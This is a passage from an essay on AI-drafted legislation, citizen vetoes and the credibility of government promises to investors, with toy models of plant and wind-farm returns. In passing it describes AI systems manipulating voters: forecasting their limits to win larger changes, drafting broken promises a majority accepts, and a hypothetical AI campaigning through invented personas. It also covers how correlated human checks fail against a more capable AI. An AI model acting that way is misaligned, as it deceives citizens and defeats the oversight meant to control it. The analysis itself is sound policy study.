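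AI systems can be fairly consistent on some policy questions. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used AI agents to imitate the committee that sets American interest rates. For meetings in 2023 and 2024, the system scored 93.75 per cent for accuracy and 93.33 per cent for stability. But it was predicting what people would decide, which doesn't test whether it would keep promises. Consistency is also not enough to attract investment, because no company would build a plant if the drafter always recommended taxing plants once they were finished.

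### Whose promise is it?

Disagreements over whether AI would solve the commitment problem or make it worse are often about who is making the promise. If it is the AI, experiments on models are the best guide. If it is the people who control the AI, investors should ask who can edit its instructions or replace it. If it is the state that enacts the drafts, courts, legislative chambers and other veto players matter as much as they did before.

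When governments use the AI systems they are building now, the state makes the promise. A tax law stays in force when a ministry switches models, and a company can take the state to court but not the AI. If an AI assured the company that its tax would never rise, it would be making what *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes as a promise that an agent has no means to keep.

The AI's behaviour still matters if officials rarely reject its drafts. Suppose the AI has a 0.6 probability of proposing a rise in the plant's tax, and the tax cannot rise without such a proposal. Officials who approve half of these proposals protect the company as well as the second body did. If they approve 95 per cent because they are busy, trust the AI or have to justify every disagreement, the probability of a rise is 0.57. The company's expected return is then 93, so it does not invest. A company should therefore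 care more about how often officials reject the AI's drafts than about whether they are allowed to.

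## Would a citizen veto over AI-drafted policy add credibility or only delay?

If busy officials approve almost everything an AI drafts, a citizen veto could let voters reject bad drafts instead. Voters have one clear advantage over officials, because nobody can fire them for disagreeing with the AI. But voters are busy too, and many may ask an AI how to vote. Nobody has yet tested such a veto, so the arguments for and against it both rely on evidence about human governments, which may not apply to AI-drafted policy.

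### Citizens as editors

In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2004) wants citizens to act as editors of the laws that their representatives draft. Newspaper editors reject some articles or ask for changes. They also influence the articles they don't change, because writers anticipate their objections, and they share responsibility for those articles because they could have stepped in. Citizens can control policy in all of these ways if they have somewhere to take their objections.

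In this account, elections and editing guard against different mistakes. Politicians who compete for votes have a reason to look for policies the public would support, so elections make a government less likely to overlook a good policy. Editing makes it less likely to adopt a bad one that suits a majority or a few insiders. Breaking a promise to an investor is usually a mistake of the second kind, so editors could help prevent it.

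The comparison still works if an AI writes the drafts, but voters are weaker editors than the ones at a newspaper because they can only accept or reject a draft. Rejection is also less of a deterrent, since an AI can produce another version in minutes, while a human author may have spent weeks on an article. Suppose voters have a 10 per cent chance of approving any one proposal to raise the plant's tax. If the government puts four slightly different versions to them in a year, and the votes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. The real figure should be lower, because voters who reject one version would probably reject the next. Still, a citizen veto over AI drafts would need a rule against resubmitting a rejected policy too soon.

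Pettit's *Depoliticizing Democracy* assumes that government by plebiscite is infeasible and would damage deliberation. Its editors are mostly individuals who challenge decisions before courts, tribunals and ombudsmen. Pettit worries that a single vivid event can turn people against a policy that works. In the 1980s, Massachusetts had relatively light criminal sentences, and its crime figures compared well with those of other states. But one terrible crime by a prisoner on leave badly damaged Governor Michael Dukakis's 1988 presidential campaign. Investors should worry about this too, because one winter of high electricity bills could turn voters against a tariff that has served them well for ten years.

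In a later summary, *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, Pettit (2025) calls for many channels of control at once, including elections, courts, independent agencies and protest, along with laws that are "relatively stable" and officials who explain their decisions in public terms. People who dislike a decision should have reason to see it as tough luck, not as the will of somebody hostile or indifferent to them. This standard protects citizens, so it does little directly to reassure a foreign company. In *Dispersing Power within the State*, Pettit argues against the obvious objection that so many checks will cause gridlock.

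### What people have proposed

A public dispute over how much to let AI decide followed an Axios report that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand decisions to superintelligent AI and thought it sometimes should. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called AI-led governance a "terrible idea", according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* (2026). Few published proposals for giving citizens a say would let them veto particular policies.

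The work closest to this question is *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025), which imagines an AI called Landru that writes better laws than politicians do. Slater argues that people would still need to authorise important decisions to be in charge of their own lives. Similarly, an assistant who orders new furniture without asking has wronged the employer, even if the employer would have ordered the same furniture. Slater would therefore let an AI draft laws if the public regularly votes on them and has access to the reasons behind them. Not everyone has to understand those reasons, as long as some people can and will explain them to the rest.

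Slater leaves open how often people should vote and on how much detail, which are the most important questions for an investor. A vote every few years on whether to keep Landru would not stop it from raising the plant's tax in between. Landru is also supposed to follow public opinion through surveys and social media and change policy at once when opinion shifts. This responsiveness is close to the opposite of the stable policy the company wants.

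Other proposals give citizens power over the AI's principles. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* suggests that a council of 100 randomly selected people choose a small set of constitutions, which are documents describing how a model should behave. A company would have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts for its model. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore wants AI models to draft a global constitution for AI from the views of hundreds of millions of users. Citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, could then ratify, amend or replace it, though no court would enforce the result.

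Team Mirai, a Japanese party that won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026, uses AI to turn citizens' complaints into policy proposals. If enough people back a proposal, the party's lawmakers may submit it to parliament, according to Existential Hope's *Supercooperation*.

| Proposal | What citizens would decide | Could they stop the plant's tax from rising? |
|---|---|---|
| Slater | Whether to authorise AI-drafted policy | Yes, if they vote on individual policies |
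| Tech Policy Press | Which constitutions official AI models follow | Only indirectly |
| Landemore | Whether to accept a global constitution for AI | No |
| Team Mirai | Which AI drafts reach lawmakers | No, and they could propose raising it |

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) apply a similar idea to a commitment problem among AI companies. Each company would do better to slow down if it could trust its rivals to do the same. Landemore and Tang argue that this trust requires verification and a witness all sides believe, and they want a global citizens' assembly to help set the pace.

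### What the veto would add to an index

Henisz's formula can illustrate how much a citizen veto might constrain an AI drafter, if we treat the AI as the executive and the voters as another actor with a veto.

| Arrangement | POLCON score |
|---|---|
| The AI's drafts take effect unchecked | 0 |
| Independent voters can veto them | 2/3 |
| Independent voters and an independent legislature can both veto them | 4/5 |
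| Both have a veto, but voters always follow the AI's advice | 2/3 |
| Both have a veto, but voters and legislators always follow the AI's advice | 0 |

A citizen veto raises the score from 0 to 2/3 only where nobody else can stop the AI, so that jump overstates the veto's usual value. If an independent legislature already has to approve the drafts, the veto raises the score from 2/3 to 4/5, or by 0.13. With two independent chambers, it would add only 0.07.

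The last row of the table matters most, because an AI could weaken several checks at once. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume that those in charge and the people they govern have roughly similar minds. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and eventually replace them, so one check can fail while the others work. If an AI is far more capable than everyone overseeing it, all these checks depend on the same inadequate ability to judge its work. Suppose three checks would each catch a broken promise half the time. One broken promise in eight would get past all three if the checks worked independently, but half would if they always succeeded or failed together.

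Rost's argument concerns a hypothetical superintelligence with a limited mandate, which people can override and must periodically reauthorise. Today's drafting systems lack a superintelligence's advantage over their overseers in judging policy. But legislators and voters who rely on the same AI for advice could lose their independence long before anyone builds such a system.

Better forecasting could also let an AI win voters' approval for a larger change without affecting the score, which doesn't depend on who makes the proposal. Suppose the plant's tax is 20 per cent, the government wants 40 and voters would like 25, so they will accept any increase that keeps it below 30. A government unsure of that limit might propose 26, while an AI that predicts voters accurately would propose just under 30.

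### Would voters make up their own minds?

There is good reason to worry that people would defer to the AI. Sorota argues in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* that voters in modern democracies are already used to leaving most decisions to politicians and experts, and that AI fits easily into this habit. Officials can fall into the habit too. The Dutch government used an automated system to monitor welfare benefits with little human involvement, and it falsely accused more than 20,000 families of fraud. The scandal contributed to the government's resignation in 2021.

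Sorota also cites a Pew Research Center study of Google searches, which found that people opened far fewer links and often stopped searching when an AI summary appeared above the results. This shows that people accept convenient answers to everyday questions, but they might take more care over a vote that affects their electricity bill.

IE University's *AI to Draft Legislation* reports a 2021 survey in which 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing parliamentarians with algorithms. Most people had not yet used a chatbot, so the result probably reflects their opinion of parliamentarians more than their trust in AI.

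Evidence on persuasion supports the same conclusion but is also indirect. In a 2024 study in *Science* that Sorota describes, a language model from Google DeepMind was better than human mediators at finding common ground in divided groups. A system that can write a statement both sides accept could presumably help draft a policy that breaks a promise but that a majority accepts. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman imagines a more extreme case, in which an AI drafts a citizens' initiative on deportation, collects the signatures within days and campaigns through many invented people. His scenario is hypothetical and doesn't show that an AI has swung a vote.

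Voters might get their advice from a different AI than the one that drafted the policy. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* expects personal assistants to suggest which ballot measures to support. This could strengthen the veto, because an assistant might spot a broken promise on page 200 of a bill. But the advice may be less independent than it seems, because an assistant from one company could share the leanings of a drafter from another. Landemore cites The Economist's comparison of 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, a study of people's beliefs. The models' values were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed, and the models tended to reduce the world's moral diversity.

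The plant example can show how much deference the veto could survive. Suppose the AI recommends its own drafts, voters follow its advice with probability *q*, and otherwise they approve half of all tax rises. Then

*a* = *q* + (1 − *q*)/2.

If voters are the only check, the company builds as long as *a* is below five sixths, which requires *q* to be below two thirds. Voters can therefore follow the AI more than half the time and still protect the company.

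The number of votes would probably affect *q*. In 2016, opponents collected enough signatures against two Swiss acts. If AI increased the number of acts 25-fold, matching the speedup DOGE claimed for rewriting regulations, the same rate of challenge would produce 50 national votes a year. Few people would study 50 laws, so many would look for a shortcut, and the AI's recommendation would be easy to find.

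AI could also make challenges more common. Tech Policy Press' *Governments Are Using AI to Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* warns that foreign states could flood public consultations with plausible, mass-produced objections. Signatures from real voters are harder to fake, but an AI could help opponents find people willing to sign. That would help a small company with no trade association behind it to challenge a tax rise, but it would also cause delay.

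Researchers could measure deference directly and fairly cheaply by asking people to vote on AI-drafted laws, some of which break an earlier promise, and showing only half of the participants the AI's recommendation. The difference in how the two groups vote would be a reasonable first estimate of *q*.

### Putting the four conditions to the voters

Suppose an AI has drafted a law that promises a wind farm a fixed price for its electricity for twenty years. A veto protects a promise like this only if the veto holder wants the promise kept, the promise is already in force, the veto covers every way of breaking it, and the government cannot easily remove the veto.

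Voters may not want to keep this promise, because they pay the tariff through their bills. If the market price of electricity falls, they gain by abolishing the tariff, and *a* could be close to 1. They would have more reason to protect the tariff if many of them sold power from their own roofs at the same guaranteed price, just as Uruguayans with pension accounts had a reason to protect those accounts. An AI drafter could write promises that voters and investors share an interest in keeping, though this would make some promises more expensive.

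The tariff also has to stay in force if nobody agrees on a change. This is simple if the law fixes it for twenty years, but harder if voters must periodically renew the AI's authority, as they might under Slater's proposal and would under a design like Rost's. If the AI's policies expired along with its mandate, voters angry about its school reforms could cancel the wind farm's tariff by accident. To prevent this, the law would need to keep existing policies in force when voters dismiss the AI.

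The veto's weakest point is probably its limited coverage. Replacing the model doesn't change the text of a law, so it wouldn't trigger a vote. But if the AI also helps run the scheme, a new model could delay the wind farm's grid connection, measure its output less generously or raise its fees.

A vote on every model update would be impractical. A government could instead give the old and new models the same thousand past cases and consult voters only if the models' decisions differed substantially. A citizens' council that chooses the model's constitution would cover some changes to its instructions, but two models can follow the same instructions very differently, as the office experiment with AI assistants showed.

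The veto would also have to last even when it became unpopular. In Slater's story, Landru's policies work well for years. Then a politician ignores its advice, with bad results, and the angry public votes to follow Landru automatically from then on. The Uruguayan experiment on gridlock suggests this is plausible, because participants became more willing to give up checks after a deadlock. As a safeguard, Pettit's later work suggests letting people change the constitution only with a supermajority that includes conflicting groups.

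A government could also make the veto advisory. Rost describes a procedure in which national parliaments can object to a draft European Union law within eight weeks. If at least a third of their votes are against it, the European Commission must review the draft, but may keep it. Parliaments first reached this threshold in 2012, when twelve objected to a regulation on the right to collective action, such as strikes. The Commission withdrew the draft, but said it did so because member governments did not support it. An investor could not rely on a citizen veto that worked this way.

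### How long should an AI's promises last?

In the lock-in model, fixing a policy for *T* periods is better than leaving the government free to change it as long as *T* is less than 1 + 2*b*/*s*. AI could affect both *b*, the loss per period from opportunistic changes, and *s*, which measures how fast the best policy changes.

| | *b* | *s* | Limit on *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 1 | 9 |
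| A better drafter makes fewer opportunistic changes | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| AI speeds up social and economic change | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Faster change, and the people who control the AI abuse it | 8 | 2 | 9 |

People who expect rapid change should therefore want short promises if they trust the drafter, and promises three times as long if they distrust whoever controls the AI. Much of the disagreement over a citizen veto may come from these two views of *b*, and neither side has good data on it.

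A twenty-year lock is hard to justify in this model, because *b* would have to be more than 9.5 times as large as *s*. But a better drafter could write promises that remain suitable as conditions change, for example by tying the tariff to inflation or the cost of new turbines. A citizen veto would also be more flexible than a lock.

### A twenty-year tariff under four designs

Suppose the wind farm costs 100 to build. The tariff pays the company 8 a year for twenty years, and without it the company would earn 3 a year on the open market. The tariff is certain for the first year. After that, the company loses it permanently with probability *h* each year. Ignoring interest, the company's expected revenue is

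60 + 5 × [1 − (1 − *h*)²⁰]/*h*.

Suppose that, with no veto, there is a 15 per cent chance each year that the AI proposes abolishing the tariff and the proposal takes effect. Expected revenue is then 92, so the company does not build.

Suppose voters can veto every draft and would approve half of the proposals to abolish the tariff. The yearly risk falls to 7.5 per cent and expected revenue rises to 113. But voters must first accept the tariff itself, and a 30 per cent chance that they refuse is a 30 per cent chance that nobody builds the wind farm. They would also have to vote on every useful adjustment, along with everything else the AI drafts. If this wears them out and they start approving nine in ten proposals to abolish the tariff, expected revenue falls to 95 and the company doesn't build.

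A third design gives voters a veto only over drafts that would reverse an earlier promise. New promises and ordinary adjustments need no popular vote, so voters have fewer questions and may consider them properly. If they again approve half of the reversals, the company expects 113 without having to win a vote first.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as a reversal. A new grid charge of 5 a year for wind farms would cost the company as much as losing the tariff. If half of the attempts to take its money were indirect, like this one, and escaped the vote, the yearly risk would be 11.25 per cent and expected revenue just over 100, so the company would barely break even. The tribunals that Pettit favours are well suited to deciding such cases. A company could ask one to rule that the charge breaks a promise and therefore needs the voters' consent.

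A veto that covers only reversals also makes promises easier to give than to withdraw. Somebody who controls the AI could use it to grant a friend's company a generous twenty-year tariff. Voters with a veto could not start a repeal themselves, and the government would not want to propose one.

The fourth design relies on courts and a contract. The government can abolish the tariff at any time, but it must then compensate the company. Suppose the yearly risk stays at 15 per cent and the company expects a court to award half its lost income. Its expected revenue is then 126, more than under any of the vetoes. The risk should also fall, because reneging is less tempting when the government has to pay for it.

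| Design | Yearly risk of losing the tariff | Expected revenue | Does the company build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 15% | 92 | No |
| Veto on every draft, attentive voters | 7.5% | 113 | Yes, if voters accept the tariff |
| Veto on every draft, tired voters | 13.5% | 95 | No |
| Veto on reversals | 7.5% | 113 | Yes |
| Veto on reversals, half of them disguised | 11.25% | 100 | Only just |
| Contract, with half of the loss repaid | 15% | 126 | Yes |

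The ranking depends on invented numbers. If the courts were slow or obedient to the government and the company expected to recover only a tenth of its losses, the contract would bring in 99 and the company would not build. Contracts also protect only the people who sign them. A family that bought an electric heater because the government promised cheap power has no contract to enforce in court. A citizen veto might protect the family, especially if millions of others had bought them too.

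### The best case on each side

Supporters of the veto can argue that AI has made policy easier to draft, and that a vote restores some of the friction that used to protect promises, which Sorota compares to a handrail. The electorate also stays the same when a ministry edits a prompt or switches models. Voters need not be especially wise or attentive, because in the plant example they could follow the AI's advice almost two thirds of the time and still make the promise credible. They may seldom have to reject anything if governments hold back in advance, as Swiss cantonal governments seem to.

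Opponents can reply that voters often gain from broken promises, and that a contract protects investors better without holding up the rest of government. Most countries also have a legislature already, so another veto adds little. Voters may also be unable to judge what they are blocking, and if the AI's reasons are hard to follow, many will vote no when in doubt, as some Swiss voters did on company taxes. Rost points out that better tools might reveal how an AI reached a decision, but could not help if the reasoning were beyond human understanding. Uninformed voting hardly matters for credibility alone, since even a coin toss would block half of all broken promises. But a coin toss would also block half of all improvements, and there will be more of those if AI makes the world change faster.

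Both cases rest on evidence from parliaments, presidents and cantons, whose drafters often took months to write a law. Swiss politicians may hold back before a vote because losing is embarrassing and wastes their work. An AI might hold back only if somebody had instructed it to avoid defeats, and that person could later remove the instruction. POLCON's calculation assumes that everyone with a veto has independent preferences, which is hard to defend where the drafter, the legislators and the voters all consult a few similar models.
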